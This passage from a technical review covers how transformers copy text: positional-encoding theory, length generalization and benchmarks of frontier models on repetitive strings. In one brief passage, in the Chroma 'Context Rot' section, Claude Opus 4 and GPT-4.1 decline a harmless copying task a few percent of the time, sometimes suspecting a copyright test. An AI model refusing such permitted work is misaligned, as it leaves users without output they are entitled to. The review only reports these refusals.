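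Each head works like a clock hand that completes a turn every q tokens. Its angle gives the remainder when the distance is divided by q. One head can't distinguish distances that are q apart, but several heads with different prime periods can together distinguish distances over a long range. The table shows two heads with periods 5 and 7.

| Distance from the marker | Remainder after dividing by 5 | Remainder after dividing by 7 |
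|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 | 6 |
| 47 | 2 | 5 |
| 48 | 3 | 6 |

Distance 12 gives the pair (2, 5), and no other distance below 35 does. Distance 47 gives the same pair because 47 − 12 = 35, which is a multiple of both 5 and 7. The pairs for distances 0 to 34 are all different, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and then they repeat.

Suppose the source has 12 tokens. After the model copies them all, the last token written is at distance 12 from the copy cue, and its pair is (2, 5). The second layer turns each hand forward by one step, which gives (3, 6), and attends to the position with that pair. That position is at distance 13 in the source and holds the end-of-input marker, which the output layer converts into a stop token. At every earlier step, the same rule finds an ordinary token and copies it. The unfinished copy can't interfere because it doesn't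 yet contain a token at the next distance.

The rule fails for a source of 47 tokens. After 12 tokens of the copy, the model again attends to the pair (3, 6), but two positions have that pair: the 13th token of the source and the end-of-input marker at distance 48. The attention splits between them, and the model may stop with 35 tokens still to copy. Periods 5 and 7 are enough for sources of up to 33 tokens, because the end marker also needs a unique pair.

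Adding periods extends the range quickly. The first eight primes, from 2 to 19, multiply to 9,699,690, so eight hands with these periods can distinguish every position in a text of several million tokens.

Low precision is enough because each hand has few possible positions, only 19 for the hand with period 19. If a hand with period q is at the wrong position, the match score falls by at least 8/q² before scaling, or about 0.02 for q = 19. By comparison, the two-layer construction of Wen and colleagues guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻¹⁴ for a text of a million tokens. Rounding even helps, because once the second layer has magnified the gap enough, the weights of all the wrong positions round to exactly zero and the model reads only one token.

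The construction needs the exact remainder when each position is divided by each period q. Small counters supply these remainders by counting from 0 to q − 1 and starting again. An error in a counter would make the model read from the wrong place. Standard transformers have no such counters, though some RoPE software calculates its angles in a more precise format than the rest of the model uses.

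*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that RoPE also repeats when its angles have finite precision. Suppose the software keeps two decimal places, so that a full turn is 6.28 radians, and one part of the encoding turns by 0.70 radians per token. After 314 tokens, that part has made exactly 35 turns and is back at its starting angle. The whole encoding repeats once all its parts are back at their starting angles at the same time. That may take an enormous number of tokens, but RoPE alone can't distinguish two positions separated by exactly that many.

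### Which designs the theorems cover

| Result | Positional encoding | What it establishes | Stop token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeat After Me*, two layers | Hard-ALiBi | Copies long strings in which no phrase of n tokens repeats | Not included |
| Wen and colleagues, one layer | Any shift-invariant encoding, including RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE | Can't copy all binary strings of up to 5 symbols (proof incomplete) | Not included |
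| Wen and colleagues, two layers | RoPE in the first layer, none in the second | Copies all binary strings up to a length set by the size of the parameters | Not included |
| Guo and colleagues, limit | NoPE, Hard-ALiBi with limited windows, ALiBi by repeated addition | Can't both complete a very long run of one token and stop | Included |
| Guo and colleagues, construction | Rotated values with prime periods | Copies every string up to N tokens | Included |

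None of these results settles whether a standard RoPE transformer with ordinary rounding can copy every string in a long context and then stop. The two-layer theorem of Wen and colleagues comes closest, but it assumes exact arithmetic and no stop token. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, trained RoPE models failed on long runs, but better weights might still exist. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether an encoding that acts on attention scores could do as well as theirs if it had the same remainders.

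All five results also require the model to write the copy directly, without intermediate tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers become strictly more powerful when they can write such tokens before answering, so a limit on direct copying may not apply to a model that can use them to track its position in the string.

### Why training may not find these solutions

To prove that some set of weights lets a transformer copy every string, a person can choose each weight by hand. Training has to find such weights by starting from random ones and making small changes that improve predictions on the training examples. Many different sets of weights may fit those examples equally well but behave differently on other texts.

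By the bound above, a model can copy at least 99.7% of random 1,000-letter strings just by matching six-letter phrases. A model trained only on such strings would gain almost nothing by also learning to count places. That may be why the small models in the previous section did poorly on unbalanced strings after training on balanced ones.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that training, and not only a lack of expressive power, steers transformers away from position-based copying. Their theorem supports this only in part. It assumes a RoPE frequency chosen to suit the maximum length, but in practice designers set the frequencies with a general formula before training. It also doesn't account for rounding. A trained model might therefore fail to count positions because it didn't learn the method in training, or because the method doesn't work with its frequencies and number format.

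Guo and colleagues removed part of this difficulty by building the prime-period rotations into a small model and training only the weights that use them. The model learned to copy, but in the run they plotted, its training loss hardly improved for roughly the first 40,000 updates and then fell sharply.

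## Does copying learned on short strings carry over to longer ones?

A transformer with a standard positional encoding can often copy longer strings than it saw in training if no token repeats, but it usually fails if tokens repeat. Correctly handling inputs longer than those in training is called length generalization. The best theory so far concerns which methods a transformer can carry out in the same way at every length. Some newer positional encodings extend copying much further, but only in models far smaller than those in wide use.

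### Writing a transformer's computation as a program

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing what a transformer computes. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Each line either changes every token separately, as a feed-forward network does, or gathers information from other positions, as attention does. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

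The induction circuit is a short program of this kind. It records the preceding token at each position, then finds the position whose record matches the last token written and outputs the token at that position. It works the same way for ten distinct tokens as for ten thousand. If tokens repeat, several records may match, and the program must then compute how many tokens it has copied, for instance by subtracting the position of the copy cue from the current position.

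RASP allows that subtraction. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) argue that transformers are unlikely to learn such arithmetic in a way that works at new lengths. Their restricted version, RASP-L, lets a program compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but not add, subtract or divide positions. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalize to new lengths if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths.

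Their copying experiments fit the conjecture. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly, but models trained on strings made from just two symbols failed to copy longer ones. Zhou and colleagues offer RASP-L only as a way to predict such results, and don't claim that the trained weights contain the program.

### Why repeated tokens fall outside C-RASP

RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program exists for a task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with an extended version of C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check which token a position holds, count the earlier positions that have some property, and add, subtract or compare the counts. It can use position only by looking back a limited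 distance or by following a pattern that repeats along the text, such as every second position.

Veitsman and colleagues write the induction circuit as a C-RASP program, which outputs *k* after *g* if the pair *g k* has occurred. The program fails once *g* has been followed by two different tokens. A longer program could match longer phrases, but it too would eventually fail on the nested strings described earlier.

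Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program avoids the problem. Imagine that Alice has the source and Bob must write the copy. Bob's half of the text can use only a fixed number of counts and similar totals from Alice's half. A count up to N takes about log₂ N bits, so Alice's message to Bob takes about C log₂ N bits, where C depends on the program but not on the length.

With ten counts and a source of 1,000 zeros and ones, the message has about 100 bits, but Bob needs 1,000 to know the source. So some different sources must produce the same message, and Bob would write the same copy for all of them. A program with more counts could handle longer strings, but it would fail in the same way once the strings were long enough. This is consistent with the constructions in the previous section, which need larger or more precise models for longer texts.

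### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues study an idealized form of training that, for each context length n, finds a transformer that is right on every input of up to n/2 tokens and is nearly as simple as possible by a certain measure. They prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, this transformer is also right on every input of up to n tokens once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't establish how large n must be. Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs and doesn't search for the simplest solution.

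The proof covers transformers that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. It also covers NoPE, but only for programs that use no positional information, which excludes the copying program above because it attends one position back. The proof doesn't cover RoPE or ALiBi.

The absence of a C-RASP program is weaker evidence than the presence of one. Huang and colleagues prove only that, under their procedure, a model will fail on a task with no such program if the test strings are sufficiently longer than the training strings. The model might still succeed at twice its training length.

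When every token is distinct, a string can't be longer than the vocabulary. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, which allows an unlimited supply of tokens and has similar guarantees.

The theory predicts experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Copying carried over to the longer inputs only when no token was repeated. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a simple machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Models generalized on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program but not on the other four.

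*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same division in transformers trained on lengths up to 200 and tested on lengths up to 500. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors know of, but notes that several problems remain.

### Does pretraining remove the limit?

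A model pretrained on billions of words might have learned a better way to copy than a model trained from scratch. To find out, Veitsman and colleagues tested their fine-tuned versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. They had trained one version for each of ten retrieval and copying tasks on lengths of up to 100 characters, and they tested each on lengths of 101 to 200. For copying, these lengths include both the source and the copy, so the training sources had at most about 50 characters.

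GPT-2 has a separate vector for each position, and it can hardly use vectors that it never trained. The researchers therefore shifted each training example by a random amount so that the model trained all 200 position vectors. They also reported only runs in which the training loss reached zero, so any failure on longer strings came from a model that had fully learned the shorter ones.

Accuracy stayed perfect on the longer strings for the six tasks with a C-RASP program, including both kinds of copying with distinct tokens. It fell on the other four, which included both kinds of copying with repeated tokens. Pretraining had not removed the limit in this model. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters at ordinary lengths for larger models, which have much longer training contexts.

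They also trained small RoPE models from scratch on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. The results mostly agreed with C-RASP, except that models trained directly on copying distinct tokens did not generalize perfectly, although the theory suggests they should. The researchers got perfect results by training a model to retrieve only the next token and then applying it repeatedly. A RoPE transformer can therefore do the task at longer lengths, but direct training didn't find the right weights.

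### Standard encodings on repeated text

Wen and colleagues trained more transformers from scratch on the unbalanced binary strings described earlier, again with 1 to 100 symbols. With enough training, models with standard encodings copied strings in this range almost perfectly, including kinds of string they hadn't trained on. But models with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE didn't reliably copy longer strings.

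The attention maps of their small RoPE model suggest why. The model's attention forms stripes on the markers around the source, which can help it track its position, but these stripes break up once the copy passes the training length. The model had learned to track its position only over the distances in its training data.

Training on longer strings doesn't solve the problem by itself. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models on source strings of 1 to 2,000 lowercase letters. Of these, 80% were made of runs of repeated letters, 10% were a single letter repeated throughout, and 10% were random. The table gives the average exact-match accuracy of three training runs at 1,993 letters, just inside the training range. In the middle column, a new run begins about every 100 letters.

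| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sine and cosine | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |

These models were trained on plenty of repetition, and the test strings were no longer than the training strings. They still had trouble with repeated letters, especially when the only difficulty was stopping at the right point. The RoPE results for a single letter also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7 percentage points.

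### Giving each token a row and a column

Wen and colleagues designed 2D-RoPE so that the distance to the next token to copy doesn't depend on the source's length. It treats text as a grid, where each line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. Half of each head's query and key dimensions encode distance in rows, and the other half encode distance in columns.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
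|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 0 | 1 | | |

The model has just written the 1 in column 3. The next symbol to copy is one row up and one column to the right. In ordinary text order, that symbol is six tokens back, but it would be 402 tokens back with a 400-symbol source. In the grid, the step is the same for both source lengths, so one attention layer can learn it.

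After training on the same strings of 1 to 100 symbols, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied every test string correctly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer models did so at up to 100 times. The tests, which included the nested strings, sampled ten strings in each length interval for each of eight training runs.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the weights with the lowest possible training loss for strings of up to L symbols copy all strings of up to L^(√d/2) symbols, where d is the number of dimensions in the head. For a 512-dimensional head, the exponent is about 11, so the bound is far beyond any practical length. But training may not reach those weights. The theorem also assumes randomly chosen rotation frequencies, whereas the experiments used a fixed formula.

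2D-RoPE depends on where the line breaks are. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between source and copy with an asterisk, it behaved much like ordinary RoPE and generalized little or not at all. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns the coordinates from the text, still generalized with the asterisk.

Sources with several lines raise another difficulty, which the single-line binary tests don't measure. The column still helps, but the number of rows between a line and its copy again depends on the length of the source. It is ten for a ten-line text and fifty for a fifty-line text.

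### What happens at 5,005 letters

Guo and colleagues tried a different remedy. They built the prime-period rotations from the previous section into a two-layer model with four heads per layer. The first-layer heads had periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. They trained the model three times on the same mix of strings as their standard models. All three trained models copied perfectly at every tested length up to 2,000 letters, the longest length used in training. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, exact-match accuracy averaged 98.0% on random letters, 99.6% on runs of letters and 99.8% on a single repeated letter.

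At 5,008 letters, the next length tested, accuracy fell to 0.35% on random letters and 25% on runs. The product of the four periods is 5,005, so two places 5,005 apart have the same four remainders. In a source of 5,008 letters, places 1, 2 and 3 have the same remainders as places 5,006, 5,007 and 5,008 respectively, and place 4 has the same remainders as the marker that ends the source.

A model that used only remainders couldn't distinguish place 1 from place 5,006. It would write the same letter at both, making an error unless the two original letters matched. In random text, all three pairs of letters match in only one string in 17,576.

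The position of the collapse is good evidence that the models learned to use the remainders. Phrase matching would not explain a failure there, since 5,008 random letters are hardly more repetitive than 5,000. The learned method doesn't depend on content, but it works only up to a limit that the designers set. A fifth head with a period of 17 would raise that limit to 85,085, if training still produced the solution.

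The remainders don't explain everything. In strings made of runs, the first three letters match the last three only about 4% of the time, yet the models copied 25% of these strings exactly. The models may also have used the fact that each letter in such a string is usually the same as the one before it.

The models from the three training runs copied 73%, 91% and 3% of strings made of a single repeated letter at length 5,008. A model can confuse one *a* with another and still copy the string correctly, but if it confuses an *a* with the end marker, it can stop in the wrong place.

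### Loops and labels

Other remedies keep the position information simple and change the computation or the text. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. This allows programs with a loop, which RASP-L excludes. For example, moving every token one place to the right is a simple step at any length, and repeating it n times moves the text n places. On tasks such as copying, parity and addition, the looped models generalized better than the baselines. The drawback is that longer texts need more repetitions. According to Guo and colleagues, the method runs the block n times to copy n tokens.

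Index tokens distinguish repeated letters in a text by labelling each position. The source *a a b* might become *1 a 2 a 3 b*, and the model would write the labels along with the letters. After the model writes the label 2, an induction head can find the earlier 2 and copy the letter that follows it.

Zhou and colleagues used such labels for addition and for parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. With labels and the digits in reverse order, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* applies the idea to reasoning that a model writes out step by step, using a set of "signpost" tokens that grows with the text.

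In this simple form, labels double the length of both source and copy, and ordinary software has to add and remove them. Longer texts also need more labels, and the model may have trouble writing labels that never occurred in training, as Lazić and colleagues found with unfamiliar variable names.

### Has any remedy worked in a large model?

In the largest test of these remedies, Wen and colleagues pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on web text. Models of the same size had the same design except for their positional encoding. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of copying unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the exact-match accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter models.

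| Encoding and test strings | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unbalanced | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE, unbalanced | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| RoPE, nested | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE, nested | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

The new encoding seems to have done little harm to performance on other tasks. The 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on common-sense and reading tests, compared with 45.9% for RoPE. In a longer comparison, with 730 million parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, models using the two encodings predicted new text about equally well. Wen and colleagues also trained the smallest models to turn measurements into Python lists. The 2D-RoPE version made perfect lists at up to three times the training length, while the RoPE version generalized only a little.

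All these scores come from models trained specifically to copy, so they don't show how well a general-purpose assistant with 2D-RoPE would copy without that training. Qwen3-8B, a larger existing model with ordinary RoPE, still made copying errors after the same training on binary strings.

The results also don't improve steadily with size. On unbalanced strings of 8,000 tokens, 2D-RoPE models scored 2.4% with 350 million parameters, 0% with 730 million and 61.8% with 1.4 billion. Training the 730-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion raised its score to 15.8%. These results are a weak basis for predicting the behavior of a 70-billion-parameter model, fifty times as large as the largest one tested.

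The evidence for the other remedies comes from even smaller models or artificial tasks. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested their prime-period rotations with RoPE, or on tasks that depend on the meaning of the retrieved tokens.

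## How accurately do current models copy text in front of them?

Large pretrained models copy short passages of ordinary prose and strings of random letters almost without error. They often fail on long, repetitive text, even when it takes up only a small part of their context. In all the tests below, the model had to write the copy itself, token by token, without running a program, which could copy a string of any length exactly. Veitsman and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions wrote code to do the copying unless the prompt told them not to.

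### Scientific papers and filler text

Veitsman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models copied short strings (10 to 50 letters and digits) almost perfectly, whether or not any symbol repeated. They tested the models on 1,500 strings of each length, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

To test longer text, the researchers took 500 passages of about 500 tokens each from papers posted on arXiv in April 2025. The papers were recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training, and the researchers expected their equations to make copying harder. Even the smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, copied every passage without a mistake, about 250,000 tokens in total. However, the researchers used these same passages to choose their prompts and kept three that gave perfect copies, so the result shows what the models can do with a suitable prompt. Even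 with no failures in 500 passages, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

The same models made mistakes when copying Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler text. Veitsman and colleagues generated 1,500 paragraphs of up to 500 tokens from one base paragraph by repeating some sentences, doubling some words and shuffling the words within sentences. Each paragraph contained only about 70 different tokens. The researchers looked for where errors begin and didn't measure how many copies were exact. They excluded copies whose length was far from the original's, because those are easy to notice, then aligned each remaining copy with its source and found the last correct token before each error.

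Almost every error began after a token that several different tokens could follow. In one case, the source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop. The model wrote "velit" instead of the full stop, as "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then continued until it reached "tempora magnam" a second time and wrote the full stop, adding 14 tokens of plausible filler to the copy.

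This is what one would expect if the models copy by matching context, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. About 32 of the 72 different tokens in an average paragraph had several successors. Frequent tokens are more likely to have several successors, so these 32 probably fill much more than half of the text, and chance alone would put a similar share of the errors there. Having several successors is also not enough to cause an error. The models perfectly copied scientific papers, which are full of words like "the" that can precede almost anything, so they must have used more than the last token to find their place. Filler text is harder because whole phrases and sentences repeat as well.

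### Repeated words and letters

*Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that builds search tools for AI applications, tested the extreme case of copying a text that repeats one word almost throughout. One prompt repeated "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in the middle. Chroma used seven pairs of words and texts of 25 to 10,000 words, testing each pair in 1,090 combinations of text length and position of the different word. It scored the copies by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the copy into the source, adjusted for length. A copy with one word missing could therefore still get a high score.

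Every model scored lower as the text got longer. The models were more likely to put the one different word in the right place if it came near the beginning. Many kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit, while others stopped too soon. GPT-4 Turbo usually wrote too many words when the source had 50 to 250, was most accurate at around 500, and wrote too few beyond that. Some models also wrote unrelated text. After many repetitions of "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro produced what looks like part of a web address about a sheriff in Orange County, California. Qwen3-8B, asked to copy 5,000 words, produced a passage about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach.

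Chroma excluded replies that made no attempt at the task, so its scores somewhat overstate how well the models would have worked for a user. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55%. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 declined because the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. These models are now well out of date, but newer ones fail in some of the same ways.

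Guo and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and counted only exact copies. In the prompt, they put a string of lowercase letters between a dollar sign and a full stop, and told the model to output only the string. They used the same three kinds of string as in their tests of small models, which were random letters, runs of letters, and one letter throughout. Each model copied 50 strings of each kind at each of five lengths (30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 letters).

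The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters). All were close to perfect on random letters but did much worse on long repetitive strings. Each condition had only 50 strings, so even a model that copied all 50 correctly could have a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

The scoring was lenient about format, so a model didn't fail just for introducing its answer with a sentence. If a reply contained several lines, the scorer removed quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases, then chose the line of letters closest in length to the source.

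Besides copies that ran on too long or stopped early, Guo and colleagues recorded many empty replies from Qwen3.5.

| Kind of string | Strings tested | Empty replies from Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 250 | 0 |
| Runs of letters | 250 | 43 (17%) |
| One letter throughout | 250 | 69 (28%) |

The score counts an empty reply as a failed copy, so part of Qwen3.5's drop in accuracy comes from not answering at all. Software can easily detect an empty reply, and a reply that runs on for thousands of letters is obvious. But a copy with 297 letters instead of 300 looks right, and a user can find the error only by counting.

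### Five frontier models in June 2026

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus between 11 and 14 June 2026. The test texts have more structure than a single repeated letter, but are still highly repetitive.

| Text to copy | Length | Strings per model |
|---|---|---|
| Nested strings of two symbols | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 50 in each of five length ranges |
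| Unbalanced strings, about 95% *a* and 5% *b* | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 50 in each of five length ranges |
| Lists of measurements | 200, 300, 400 or 500 numbers | 50 at each length |
| A short block repeated, with random changes | 1,000 symbols | 50 at each of 16 settings |

The prompts for the first two tests described the task as a copying test and instructed the model to output only the sequence. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. The strings were short for such models, some of which can read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Newer models have come out since June, and these scores may not apply to them.

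The last test in the table covered only GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen. It gives the best evidence about the cause because it keeps the length fixed. A string has about 20 changed symbols at the lowest rate of change, 2%, and about 250 at the highest, 25%. All three models copied more accurately when there were more changes.

If the difficulty were remembering the text, strings with 20 changes should have been easier to copy than strings with 250, not harder, because they take far less information to describe (the block, plus a short list of exceptions). But each change also provides a landmark that context-based copying can use to find its place in the text.

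### Lists of numbers

The lists of measurements resemble a real task more closely. Wen and colleagues simulated nine kinds of signal, such as a pendulum, a pulse train and a rectified electric current, and rounded the values to two decimal places. The scorer compared only the numbers in the model's Python list with the source, so extra spaces or a missing bracket didn't count as errors.

Each of these lists also repeats a cycle of 2 to 10 values exactly until it reaches the required length. A list of 500 values with a five-value cycle contains the same five numbers 100 times. A model can write the next value correctly just by continuing the cycle, and needs to track its place in the list only to stop at the right point. This makes the test more like the single-letter strings of Guo and colleagues than it first appears. Noise from real sensors would break up the repetition and probably make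 the readings easier to copy.

Numbers that don't repeat pose a different problem, because nothing in the text helps the model recover from a wrong digit. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, each with 28 digits, and asked for Python code that contained them. In one prompt, they asked only for a separate variable for each number. In the other, they also asked for code to add the numbers up, and they ruled out lists and arrays so that the model had to write a separate constant for each number. They tested 11 models with downloadable weights and ran each combination of model, prompt and length about 100 times.

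The score was the share of numbers that appeared anywhere in the output with every digit correct. It ignored order, so a model could swap two variables' numbers and still get a perfect score. A run was perfect if its output contained all the numbers. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | 100 numbers: average share | 100 numbers: perfect runs | 300 numbers: average share | 500 numbers: average share |
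|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 100% | 73.90% | 35.87% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.85% | 99.01% | 52.86% | 25.88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 66.50% | 23.22% | 1.47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 94.50% | 11.33% | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 94.50% | 3.68% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 44.79% | 0% | 3.71% | 2.63% |
| Codestral 22B | 9.39% | 0% | 0.56% | 0.45% |

Across all 11 models, the average share fell from 63% at 100 numbers to 16% at 300 and 7% at 500. (The paper gives 16% as the overall figure at 300 numbers, but its figures for individual models average 17%.) No run with 300 or 500 numbers was perfect.

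With 100 numbers to copy, errors clustered much more in some models than in others. DeepSeek-R1 reproduced a smaller share of the numbers than Llama 3.3, but 94.5% of its runs were perfect, compared with 66.5% for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1's errors must have been concentrated in a few bad runs, because independent errors would have left only about 7% of its runs perfect. Llama 3.3's errors were spread more evenly. Independent errors would have left about 72% of its runs perfect, which is close to the observed share.

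The results for longer lists are harder to interpret, because something other than copying ability may have limited them. The best run by gpt-oss 120B contained 269 numbers when the list had 300, and 271 when it had 500. For gpt-oss 20B, the best runs contained 265 and 259. The counts barely changed with the length of the list, as if the output had always ended at about the same place. Haque and colleagues suspected a limit on output length but couldn't prove it, because they didn't have the lengths of the raw outputs. If such a limit ended the replies after about 270 numbers, even a flawless copier would have scored only 90% on the list of 300 and 54% on the list of 500.

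A fixed limit doesn't explain all of these results. On average, gpt-oss 120B reproduced about 222 numbers when given 300, but only about 179 when given 500. The smaller gpt-oss model fell from about 159 to 129. About 45% of the runs with 300 numbers, and 56.5% of those with 500, contained none of the numbers, whereas a copy that ended too early would still contain the first few. Haque and colleagues believe that the models lost track of their progress, though some of them may also never have received the whole prompt.

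Model size did not reliably predict success. With 100 numbers, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was perfect in 94.5% of its runs, while the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model was never perfect. Differences in training or in how the researchers ran the models probably mattered more.

### Are the models failing at copying, or at something else?

**Tokenization.** A tokenizer may combine several repeated letters or digits into one token. Wen and colleagues controlled for this in the nested strings by choosing symbols that were each a single token for the model being tested. They used 0 and 1 for Gemini and Qwen, and 000 and 111 for the other three models, whose tokenizers tend to group digits. The models still failed, so merged tokens can't be the main cause in that test.

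The strings of *a* and *b* are a less clean test of copying. The source had a space before each letter, which made every letter a separate token, but the prompt included an instruction not to add spaces. The scorer ignored spaces, so outputs could pass with or without them. But a model that left the spaces out would write strings like "aaaaab", which tokenizers often split into tokens of several letters. Its output tokens would then no longer match the source tokens one to one, and it would have to convert between the two while copying.

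Guo and colleagues didn't control how the tokenizers split their strings. One OpenAI tokenizer splits a run of 300 *b*s into 75 identical four-letter tokens, so the model has fewer tokens to copy but still has to stop after the right number. A run of 301 would also need a different token for the remainder. Random letters get split into uneven pieces too, yet the models copied them almost perfectly, so awkward tokens alone aren't enough to cause the failures.

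Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This could help with repetition if the model numbered the symbols in its notes, much as index tokens do. Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and at medium, Gemini at low and medium, and the other two models with reasoning off. Neither study reports results at the highest settings, so more reasoning might remove some of the errors. But an agent that copies a value into a function call in the middle of a task may not reason about the copying.

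**Output limits** probably distorted the study by Haque and colleagues, but they are unlikely to explain the copying errors in the other two studies from 2026. Guo and colleagues allowed 20,000 output tokens for strings of at most 3,000 letters. In the nested test, Wen and colleagues allowed at least 8,192 tokens for at most 4,095 symbols, and they report that every request received a valid response. Their limit for the strings of *a* and *b* was tighter, at four tokens per symbol plus 128, or 640 tokens for a string of 128 symbols. If a model's hidden reasoning counts towards that limit, it could use up much of it before the copy begins. This would hurt short strings most, but the models did worse on long ones.

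Wen and colleagues deliberately chose strings with repeated parts, and people rarely ask a chatbot to copy text like 3,000 identical letters. The failure rates in these tests therefore don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. But some real data is repetitive, such as DNA sequences, server logs and tables that are mostly zeros. A model may copy the distinctive parts of such a file perfectly but leave out a few of the rows that look alike.

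In these tests, only the passages from scientific papers are ordinary prose, and the longest are about 500 tokens. These passages can't show whether a model would copy a 20,000-token contract exactly, or leave the rest of a document unchanged while editing one paragraph. If a model made independent errors at a rate of one in a million tokens, it would copy 98% of such contracts perfectly. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would copy 82% perfectly. Veitsman and colleagues checked 250,000 tokens, which is too few to tell these two rates apart with confidence.

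## Does the meaning or familiarity of the text affect copying?

Both meaning and familiarity can affect copying. A transformer may be unable to write a token that it rarely or never saw in training, even when that token is in its input. It may also replace unlikely wording with more likely wording. Researchers understand the first problem well, and it affects few real strings. The second could affect any text that contains a mistake or an unusual phrase, and there is less evidence about it in current models.

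### Recognizing a new symbol and writing it

A transformer can recognize that two new symbols match more easily than it can write one of them. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proves results about both tasks. For recognition, a model trains on pairs labeled +1 if the symbols match, such as AA and BB, and −1 if they differ, such as AB and BA. The test uses new symbols, such as CC and CD. A wide enough one-layer transformer learns this rule if it gets enough examples with enough different symbols. Fully connected networks, which have no attention, fail however many examples they get, as Marcus had argued.

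The difference comes from attention, which compares tokens directly by taking dot products. The model can use these to tell which positions hold the same token, and the pattern of matches is the same for CC as for AA. The proof covers an idealized transformer in which training changes only the last layer.

Outputting a symbol that wasn't in the training data is harder. In the simplest version of the task, the model reads one symbol and must output the same one. It trains on A, B and C and is then tested on D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that in a model with a single attention layer and very long token vectors, the first training steps make the model better at copying A, B and C but hardly any better at copying D.

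With only one token to read, attention puts all its weight on that token, so the model is just a matrix that turns the token's vector into an output vector. Training on A changes what the matrix does to vectors that point in roughly the same direction as A's. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so training on A barely changes the output for D, which is the problem Marcus's "blicket" example describes.

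The paper fixes this by adding b times the identity matrix to each head, where b is a single trainable number. The identity matrix returns any vector unchanged, so when training on A raises b, the model also gets better at copying D. A second number per head makes it easier to match identical tokens. These two numbers per head added 288 parameters to a GPT-2 model with 117 million, and the model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better. Some heads in ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already have a similar structure, so large-scale training may provide part of this fix on its own.

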